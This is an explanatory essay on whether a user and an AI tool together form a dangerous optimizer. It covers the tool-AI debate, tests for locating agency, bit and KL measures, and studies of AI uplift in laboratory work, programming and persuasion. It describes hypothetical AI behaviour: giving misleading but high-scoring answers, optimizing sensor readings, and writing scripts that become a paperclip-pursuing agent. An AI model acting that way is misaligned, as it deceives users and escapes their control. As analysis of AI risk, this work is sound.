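# The human-plus-tool system as the real optimizer

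## The claim and where it came from

An AI tool produces answers, designs or plans to serve its user's goals and pursues no goal of its own. Most of the early worry about very capable AI concerned systems with goals, which might act against the people who built them. One proposal was therefore to build powerful AI only as tools. An objection nearly as old as the proposal is that a person and a powerful tool together form a system that pursues a goal, and may pursue it very effectively. If so, building tools moves the danger from the machine to the combination of machine and user rather than removing it.

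A driver using a route planner is an example of a human-plus-tool system, meaning a user and a tool taken together as one system that acts on the world. The driver enters an address, and the planner scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Nothing in the program depends on whether the car ever moves. The driver may reject the route, perhaps because of a toll bridge, and ask for another before setting off. The car would reach the same address from many different starting points, even if a road closed along the way. A system that reliably pushes the world toward a small set of outcomes from many starting points is an optimizer, and its optimizing power is how strongly it narrows the outcomes, which researchers have ways to quantify. The planner alone doesn't move the car, so the optimizer here is the human-plus-tool system. The driver chose the address,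 and the planner would have computed the same route whatever the driver's reason for the trip.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The proposal to build advanced AI on this pattern reached a wide readership in May 2012, in a long post on the web forum LessWrong. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The Institute expected that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, and that it would maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. The Institute wanted to work out in advance how to write a function that fits what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of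 a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that the function was safe. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without a feedback loop.

Karnofsky thought a tool would supply the feedback, and his model was Google Maps. An agent, in his terms, calculates which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D, and then executes A. A tool does the same calculation but then summarizes it for the user, including what A would probably cause and which other actions score well. Programmers can replace executing A with summarizing, or the reverse, wherever the calculation is a separate step, which he believed was true of nearly all modern software. He also distinguished the tool from the "Oracle AI" of earlier discussions, which he understood as an agent with its own utility function, kept locked in a box. A tool has no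 such function, so he saw no reason to expect its summaries to deceive anyone. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user could look at the ranking and change the parameters.

With A* for the action that scores highest on P, the three arrangements look like this:

- agent: execute(A*)
- tool: report(A*)
- human-plus-tool system: execute(choose(report(A*)))

The last line differs from the first only in what happens between the calculation and the act. The user also supplies P. So if the pair is safer than the agent, the person must be adding that safety by setting the goal or by checking the report before acting on it.

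Karnofsky gave most weight to people checking the output. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, he described how this would work if someone found an efficient approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideally intelligent agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the output and, if the policy looked destructive, adjust the program until it produced one that looked safe. They would then carry out that policy by other means. After enough rounds, they might automate more of the process.

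Some people had argued to Karnofsky that incautious developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He answered that such developers would ignore safety theory too, and that the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. He did not discuss the related case in which someone gains power by following the advice of a tool that works exactly as intended.

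### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered that summer in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of the paper defends the Institute's research programme, but one part concerns what happens when people use a planner's output. Karnofsky had sketched the tool in a few lines of code, and Yudkowsky counted four components in the sketch that nobody knew how to build. They would have to infer what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying every possible plan, and explain the result.

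The user's check depends most on the explaining component. Suppose Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move. If the user asks why, it can offer only a search tree of billions of move sequences. Or suppose a planner names a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein cures cancer. Humans cannot verify for themselves that the amino acid chain will fold into that protein. After a dozen such answers, the user is taking plans on faith, and the "choose" function above no longer serves as a check.

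If plans must be understandable, the explanation itself becomes something to optimize. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that there is no cure and that death is near and certain. In despair, the patient commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate, so the answer scores perfectly on everything the system measured. Scoring answers by how good the final outcome is, instead of by their accuracy, creates a different problem, because the best-scoring answer may be a false statement that leads the user to a good outcome.

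Yudkowsky raised a further difficulty in his answer on AIXI. Hutter's equation scores the data that reach the system's sensors, and Yudkowsky said that making such a system optimize a feature of the outside world instead was an unsolved problem. A user who wanted a particular outcome in the world would get a plan for making the sensor readings look right.

*Tools versus agents*, another post from the debate, raises a similar worry. In the hopeful version, a user asks for a way to prevent human suffering and the tool lists two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. The user picks the second. The post considers it more likely that the tool would produce a long list with many methods of mass killing. The user can still discard the plans whose descriptions make the harm obvious. Plans like the protein are harder to reject because the description looks fine and the user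 has no way to test it.

Yudkowsky did not say that the human step is worthless, and none of this shows that it is. He wrote that anyone deciding to build such a planner would have to understand "on a technical level what exactly gets accomplished" by routing its plans through a human. He added that he had thought about the question but had not got far in stating the answer precisely. The two men disagreed about how much the user's check is worth, and neither had a measurement to settle it.

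### The comparison of S1 and S2

One commenter on Karnofsky's post called the distinction between tools and agents tangential. The commenter compared two systems that efficiently achieve the same goal. One is a person using a tool, and the other is an agent that is not a person. The commenter agreed that the tool is not an agent, but could not see why anyone should prefer the first system to the second. The commenter thought the important question was whether one endorses the goal.

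The argument depends heavily on its set-up. By stipulation, both systems reach the same G, so the comparison leaves out anything that might lead a person to choose a different goal from the one a machine ends up with, or to stop halfway. The remaining point is sound. If the goal is bad and the human and tool achieve it efficiently, the fact that it came from a person doesn't help the victims.

Another reader gave two answers, both questioning the stipulation. The first was that the human probably already has a morality, supplied by evolution, so nobody has to solve the very hard problem of writing one down. This answer concerns where G comes from, since a programmer who builds S2 must specify the goal correctly, while P in S1 simply has goals, along with any scruples about pursuing them. The second answer was that society could give almost everyone access to the tool, so that people with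 tools would counterbalance one another. Any single pair would still be as dangerous as before, and the other pairs would have to contain it.

The first commenter accepted both points but was gloomier, arguing that evolved human morality is unreliable and that, if it is nearly the best available, it might be wiser to keep both T and A from ever reaching that level of optimizing power. The other replied that humanity is not so bad, since people made the present world, mostly on purpose, and held to the main point that using existing humans avoids the problem of whether the programmers coded what they meant. The two agreed on that narrower point. Neither tried to settle the factual questions of whether evolved morality holds up in someone with far more power than people have had before, and whether wide access produces balance.

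A comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* quotes an example from Jaan Tallinn, who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011, that shows how little the source of goals needs to contribute. Tallinn imagined a powerful question-answering system that is itself restrained, connected to a trivial "master" program. The master program repeatedly asks which packets to send to the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Virtually all the intelligence is in the answers, yet the combination is disastrous. Replacing the master program with a person gives S1 with a terrible G, except that a person can reconsider.

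### The claim in three premises

The argument that runs through these exchanges has three premises.

1. The tool forwards its user's goals and has none of its own.
2. A tool that forwards those goals well makes the user much stronger.
3. Strong optimization is dangerous when the goal, or the check on it, is faulty.

A user with a good enough tool therefore forms a strong optimizer, which is dangerous whenever the user's goal is harmful or the user cannot tell a good result from a bad one. This conclusion is weaker than the commenter's suggestion that S1 and S2 are on a par, because a human-plus-tool system could be much safer than an agent and still be dangerous.

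The first premise is an assumption that grants the defenders of tools what they most want. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its designers or users did not want, so a tool without goals cannot be misaligned in that sense. Whether anyone can build such a tool is a separate dispute, and readers disagreed from the start about what counts as one. In the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one reader described tools and agents as two ways of using the same optimization process, in which a tool reports the plan and an agent carries it out. A second definition in that discussion was that a tool is a system whose goal someone else has set. An automated taxi told to drive to the airport is an agent by the first definition and arguably a tool by the second. The premises fit the first definition best because it leaves the user something to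 do between the plan and the action.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that agents have an economic advantage over tools that wait for human approval because agents are better at acting. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* joked in code about what human approval might lead to: the user types in "peace on earth" as the goal, the program reports its best action, the user presses Enter to approve it, and two years later only crickets are left.

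The second premise is empirical, and a route planner barely supports it, since most drivers would have found the address anyway. One exchange in the 2012 debate considered a dictator who asks a very capable tool how to take over the world. A sceptic objected that the dictator is still a person who thinks at human speed, will die, and can be assassinated, and that her plan cannot unfold faster than her victims can react. Others replied that the tool would also advise her on guarding against assassins and living longer. One of them concluded that such a tool is no safer than the dictator, though somebody might be able to take it away from her. Experiments can determine which human limits a tool lifts, and by how much.

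Karnofsky's feedback loop is the natural reply to the third premise. A user who proceeds in small steps and checks each result will catch many errors, provided the errors are visible. The reply doesn't address a user who wants to cause the harm.

If the premises hold, the danger may shift to misuse, concentration of power, and the Goodhart effect. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a working tool for a harmful goal. Power becomes concentrated when a few people with the strongest tools gain control over others, and existing checks can no longer limit that control. The Goodhart effect occurs when a tool optimizes hard for a proxy that the user can observe and select on, and a gap opens between that proxy and what the user wants.

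## How to tell which part of the system does the optimizing

The argument treats a user and a tool as one optimizer. This seemed obvious for the driver with the route planner, since the planner doesn't move the car. Someone could still object that only the driver wants to get anywhere, or that the planner does all the difficult work. It can help to disturb the system and see whether it recovers, to change what its actions lead to and see which part responds, or to replace a part and see what happens to the outcome. These tests identify different things even when the driver and planner are the same.

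### Disturbing the system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, called its basin of attraction, despite disturbances on the way. Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes some walls overnight, the builders put them back, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion have no such tendency, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest.

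The driver and the planner pass this disturbance test together, because the car still reaches the address when a road is closed. Flint would also ask how many kinds of disturbance the system survives, and how large they can be. He compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it there. A barrier would stop the ball alone, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The planner similarly lets the driver find the address from an unfamiliar city at night, when alone she could find it only from a few streets away.

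The planner can pass a disturbance test by itself, but the target is then a state of the computer's memory in which the best route is stored, not a position of the car. Flint describes a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. A planner that searches in this way would also recover if someone scrambled its current best route.

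Flint declines to divide the larger system any further. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could earn nothing without it. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks the question of which part does the optimizing has no general answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He recommends that we "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and look at whole systems. He does allow that some systems divide more clearly than others. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object, while a growing tree has no such division. The driver and planner together resemble the robot, with the car as the thing they move, but the disturbance test cannot separate the human part of that engine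 from the software part.

### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to identify which parts of a system are agents. It defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit does meet the definition, since it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

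The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and steps left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse learns to step right. If the experimenters moved the cheese mostly to the left, it would learn to step left, and if the ice made it slip more often than not, it would learn to step away from the cheese. If the experimenters then cut the connection between the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops reacting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Similarly, a change in the mouse's behaviour counts as a decision only if it disappears when the behaviour no longer affects anything.

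Because of that last condition, the driver is an agent by this adaptation test and the planner isn't. Suppose the city reverses a one-way street. The driver changes her route when she hears about it, but she would have no reason to change it if turning the wheel no longer moved the car. A planner with live traffic data also changes its routes, but it would keep doing so even if nobody were looking at the screen.

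Whether a tool counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished policy doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment. A navigation company that kept retraining its planner on drivers' behaviour could therefore create an agent consisting of the planner and its retraining process, even if the planner in each car isn't an agent by itself. That agent's target might be the number of hours people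 spend in the app.

### Swapping the goal and swapping the tool

Another test is to replace one part of the system and compare the outcomes. It builds on a property Flint calls retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory registers will make his example robot move a vase to a different spot, but no comparable change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

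The user's goal determines where the system ends up, and the tool determines how well it gets there. If a driver using a route planner is given a new address, the car goes there as reliably as it went to the old one. If the driver uses a paper map instead of the planner, the car still goes to the same address, but it arrives later and takes more wrong turns.

Kenton and colleagues point out that intervening on almost anything changes the distribution of outcomes, which is a problem for any test of this kind. New tyres, for example, also affect when the car arrives. The test is informative only if it distinguishes a change in the system's target from a change in how reliably the system reaches it. The planner, like the tyres, affects reliability. The two differ in how much they contribute, and that has to be measured.

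Replacing a tool can also change what the system optimizes for. Suppose the new planner favours routes past restaurants that pay its maker. The car still reaches the address, so a test has to compare routes as well as destinations to show that the planner's ranking determines part of the outcome, which the driver may never notice.

### Where the tests disagree

The results of the two tests differ most when the user does almost nothing. In Tallinn's oxygen example, the user is only a program that keeps asking a powerful answering system which packets to send. The combination passes the disturbance test, since it would keep finding new ways to remove oxygen as people blocked the old ones. Neither component passes the adaptation test, because the program repeats its question whatever happens, and the answering system would give the same answers even if nobody sent the packets.

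The combination does pass, however, when treated as a single unit. The packets leaving the building would change if the network worked differently, provided the answering system had the new information. They would stop depending on the network if packets could no longer affect the oxygen. Testing the components separately would therefore miss the dangerous agent that they form together. The substitution test also shows that one line of text, the question, controls the direction of the whole system.

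Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with a similar structure. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and the other, the actor, takes the action the critic scores highest. The system can be modelled correctly either by treating actor and critic as two agents or by merging them into one, and the merged model clearly shows an incentive to control the world. An analyst might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. Because the critic aims only at accurate predictions, the analyst would then conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world or the reward, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong. A user who follows a tool's advice without question is in the actor's position, so finding that the tool aims only at accurate answers doesn't establish what the user and tool will do together.

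### Strong answers without an agent

Veedrac's forum post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that searching for an agent can miss the source of the danger. In the story it tells, a developer has built a text-prediction model with excellent intuition but no wants or memory. Each answer comes from the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. When the developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model's answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

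Veedrac insists that there is no hidden motive behind the script. The model had learned that language models can write simple programs, and a script that exploits this is a good answer to the question. In the story, the developer doesn't run the script. If the developer had, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders with an online shop. Veedrac also describes a worse possibility, in which copies of the program improve one another's coordination until they form a powerful system that pursues only paperclips.

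The developer then tries to remove the agent. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it can recommend running another model. So the developer decides to open a paperclip factory and use the model only for advice. The advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology, which works very well as a factory and remains under the developer's control. But this machine could kill everyone if someone sent it the wrong string of bits. The developer shuts it down and asks only for improvements to ordinary technology. Computers get much better, AI becomes easier to build, and somebody else builds a dangerous one. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because that brings dangerous things within reach. The agent only has to "pump the optimality machine", so it can be a few badly written scripts.

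This thought experiment assumes a model whose answers are far better than anything in its training data. It also depends on the question being broad. A route planner can only return a route, however long it searches, but the best way to get paperclips could be almost anything. Veedrac also concedes that people can hold back more easily when no agent is acting for them, and the developer who reads the script but does not run it comes to no harm. Still, the argument shows that a negative result on the adaptation test is weak reassurance. The developer also needs to know how strongly the process behind an answer selected it, regardless of who then acts on it.

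### Counting bits

Yudkowsky had already proposed a measure of selection in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), four years before his exchange with Karnofsky. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing is optimizing. One adds up the default probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes a logarithm:

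bits = log₂(1 / default probability of doing at least this well)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example of measuring optimization in bits. If someone gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, chance would do at least as well one time in four, so the result counts as 2 bits. Each further bit halves that probability, so a one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits.

The count applies to outcomes, so it doesn't require identifying an agent first. A commenter on that post objected to this feature. Suppose two buttons are equally easy to press, but one produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which depends on how the searcher works. A user who presses Enter to accept a tool's plan makes hardly any effort,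 but the result may still be one that chance would almost never produce. Power is the relevant quantity for judging a human-plus-tool system.

### How much the user and the tool each add

To divide the selection between driver and planner, one needs a model of how each of them chooses. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, in which someone draws n candidates at random, ranks them by a score and keeps the best. Developers use it to improve the output of language models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this procedure moves the results away from unselected ones. For each result, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the selection has made it, and then average over the results that the selection produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. If no two candidates tie,

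KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of all candidates that a given candidate beats. Without selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that all n draws fall below u is uⁿ, so the best of them has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection raises its likelihood. For the best draw, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of this factor averages ln n − (n − 1)/n.

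The KL figure differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's count. The formula correctly gives a single random draw 0 nats, while his count gives it an average of 1.44 bits because some draws score well by chance.

Now suppose the candidates are workable routes to a distant address, scored by driving time. The driver takes the quickest of eight routes. These might be random, or the planner might have picked each one from a separate set of 1,024 random routes. In the second case, if driver and planner rank routes the same way, her final choice is the best of 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 routes.

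| Selection | Routes examined | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver picks from 8 random routes | 8 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| Planner screens 1,024 routes and shows the best | 1,024 | 5.93 | 8.6 |
| Planner screens, driver picks from the 8 it shows | 8,192 | 8.01 | 11.6 |
| Driver alone, over ten legs of a trip | 80 | 12.0 | 17.4 |
| Driver and planner, over ten legs of a trip | 81,920 | 80.1 | 115.6 |

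On a single trip, the planner contributes 5.93 nats and the driver's choice adds 2.08. Picking one route in eight is worth only 1.20 nats when she does it without the planner. It adds more with the planner because picking the best of eight good routes also pushes the result further up the range the planner already favours. We could equally count the driver first, at 1.20 nats, and credit the planner with the remaining 6.81. Her share of the total is then 15% instead of 26%. The total is 8.01 nats in either order, and no fact about the trip determines which division is correct.

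Repetition matters more than the size of each search. Suppose the trip has ten legs and the driver chooses afresh among eight routes on each, without the planner. The divergences add up to 12.0 nats, although she has looked at only 80 routes. To match that with one choice, she would need about 460,000 candidates. With the planner's help on every leg, the total is 80.1 nats, and a single choice would need more than 10³⁵ candidates. Divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling a large search adds only about 0.69 nats, while another round adds the full amount again. Karnofsky relied on repeated rounds of feedback to keep a tool safe. Those rounds give people chances to catch errors, but they also greatly increase the pair's optimizing power.

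These figures are accurate only when there are many distinct candidates. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The best of eight draws then gives 0.67 nats, not the 1.20 the formula predicts, and no number of draws can exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the better outcome every time. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most common candidate is far below 1, so that the same candidate rarely turns up twice. If only a dozen sensible routes lead to the address, 8,192 draws are mostly repeats and the figure of 8.01 nats is much too high.

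Real tools also don't search by drawing candidates at random. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019) objects to equating n bits of optimization with 2ⁿ sampled points, because most methods use earlier results to decide where to look next. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the score, usually needs far fewer points. A long search may only mean that the method is inefficient or the problem is hard. The 1,024 candidates in the example are therefore best read as a measure of how good the displayed routes are, however the planner found them.

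The count leaves out who chose the goal. A driver rushing a child to hospital and a driver fleeing a robbery get the same 8.01 nats. It also takes the ranking as given. If the driver picks among the planner's eight routes by something unrelated to driving time, such as the scenery, her choice adds nothing as measured by the planner's score, and the total falls to 5.93 nats. If the score is a poor guide to what she wants, the count is just as high but she is worse off, which is how a Goodhart effect begins. The count also depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't distinguish a route that saves an hour from one that saves a second.

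### When "the real optimizer" is a matter of fact

Some of the disagreement between the tests comes from how people describe the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that which variables their method labels as decisions depends on which ones the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the method labels its immediate effects as decisions instead. The method also has trouble with a person and a robot that share a goal. In their example, the robot has to infer the person's preferences from what the person does, and the algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it, since the example breaks one of the assumptions behind their proof. The mistake matters for tools because it shows that when a helper works toward exactly the same outcome as the person it helps, the method can't distinguish the two by their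 responses.

The count of bits raises a similar problem because it depends on a default distribution. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued over whether the number describes the world or only an observer's expectations. One noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the count depends on what one takes to be normal, and working that out may be most of the problem. But for a user with a tool, a natural candidate for the default is what the same person would achieve without it.

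Once people agree on the parts, the outcome and the baseline, the remaining questions have factual answers. For example, they can test whether the driver reaches the address from a strange city without the planner, and whether the car goes somewhere else when she changes her mind about the destination. If someone calls the planner "the real optimizer" and means that the driver would be lost without it, an experiment could refute the claim. Anyone who accepts the results of all such experiments and still prefers to call the driver or the pair the real optimizer is choosing a description. Choosing between 15% and 26% for the driver's share is also a choice of description.

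Some descriptions are still more useful than others for a given purpose. The actor and critic show that looking at the parts separately can hide an influence that only the combination exerts, so it makes sense to treat a user and a tool as one system when asking how much they could do. For someone who wants to prevent a harmful outcome, the useful division depends on what that person can change. For example, the police can take away a getaway driver's planner and leave her with a paper map. Based on the substitution test, they should expect her to head for the same place but reach it less reliably.

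## How much stronger tools make their users

Researchers use experiments to measure a tool's uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the tool than without it. A route planner gives a small uplift to a driver who arrives ten minutes sooner and a large one to a driver who could never have found the address alone. Studies of AI tools in laboratory work and programming have found anything from no detectable gain to a several-fold one. The gain is often large for the part of a job that the tool does and much smaller for the whole job.

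### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that could also serve an attacker. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the web. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work or which materials to use.

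Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. More people with AI grew cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range allows for a slight loss or a doubling, but a tenfold gain looks very unlikely.

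The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For molecular cloning, they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps. The models are now more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much current models would help with planning, though users would still have to do the lab work themselves.

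### Programmers

In programming, the tool can do much of the work itself. Early tools suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments in which companies gave such a tool to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, the tool increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

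A smaller trial in early 2025 produced the opposite result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time. A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

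METR believes the true gain is larger because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing from the data. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but two with AI. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore no longer describes these developers well, but the follow-up data can't show how much faster they have become.

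*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is added to the shared program. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

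Some of that rise reflected changes across the whole company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. The study was not randomized. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, since it paid for unlimited AI use and its developers could use models released as recently as February 2026.

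Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been chance. Seniority made no clear difference among engineers. Daniotti et al. (2025), however, analyzed 30 million code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that AI had raised overall output by 3.6%, with experienced programmers getting nearly all of the gain.

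These counts don't measure how much of the extra code reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain through successive stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. With all three, developers made 180% more commits, which are small saved sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program. Developers may have adopted the tools just when they were about to work harder, which would inflate all the figures but would not by itself explain why the gain shrinks at each stage.

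Another way to measure a tool's contribution is to keep the task fixed and change the tool. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer tool.

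An accidental model swap seems to have had much less effect on everyday work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about developers who lost access to Fable 5 for two and a half weeks in June 2026. Most went back to Opus 4.8, and their merge rate barely changed. The evidence is second-hand, and the models probably differed less than in METR's pilot. But merging also depends on reviewers and on deciding what to build, and a faster coding model may not change either.

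### The slowest step

Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight for drafting and two for checking. A tool that drafts ten times faster cuts the eight hours to 0.8, but the person still needs two hours to check the result. The whole job now takes 2.8 hours, so it is only 3.6 times faster. If the tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

speed-up = 1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

Here p is 0.8 and s is 10, which gives 1/0.28, or 3.57. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

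| Arrangement | Drafting (hours) | Checking (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Tool drafts 10 times faster | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Tool drafts 100 times faster | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Tool drafts and checks 10 times faster | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

If a person spends two hours checking, faster drafting can make the job at most five times faster. Even that limit assumes that machine drafts take no longer to check than human ones. If checking took four hours, the tool that drafts ten times faster would make the job only 2.1 times faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

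The same rule explains why large time savings on single tasks don't make workers more productive by the same factor. METR (2026) estimated from session records that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The researcher called this range a soft upper bound on the true uplift, because people who finish the tasks they give to AI ten times faster don't necessarily produce ten times as much value.

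Demirer and colleagues found an even tighter limit. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI-produced code and the human effort at the next stage, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. An elasticity of zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is 0.25. To see what that implies, treat the 80% and 20% of the example as the weights of drafting and checking in a standard production function:

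gain = (0.8 × 10ʳ + 0.2)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the result is 3.57, as before. With an elasticity of 0.25, r is −3 and the result is only 1.71, which even infinitely fast drafting would barely increase. The weights are only illustrative, but the calculation shows how a very large increase in code can produce a modest increase in finished software. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, the limit applies again at each stage.

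The laboratory trial fits the same pattern. Advice was a small part of the job, and the participants still had to do the physical work. The models also gave bad advice on some steps, so s was close to or below one for those steps.

### When the tool works alone

A person can escape the limit by letting the tool do every step. Persuasion experiments show how effective this can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations. The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o, first released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved their partners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

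In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. In the policy experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

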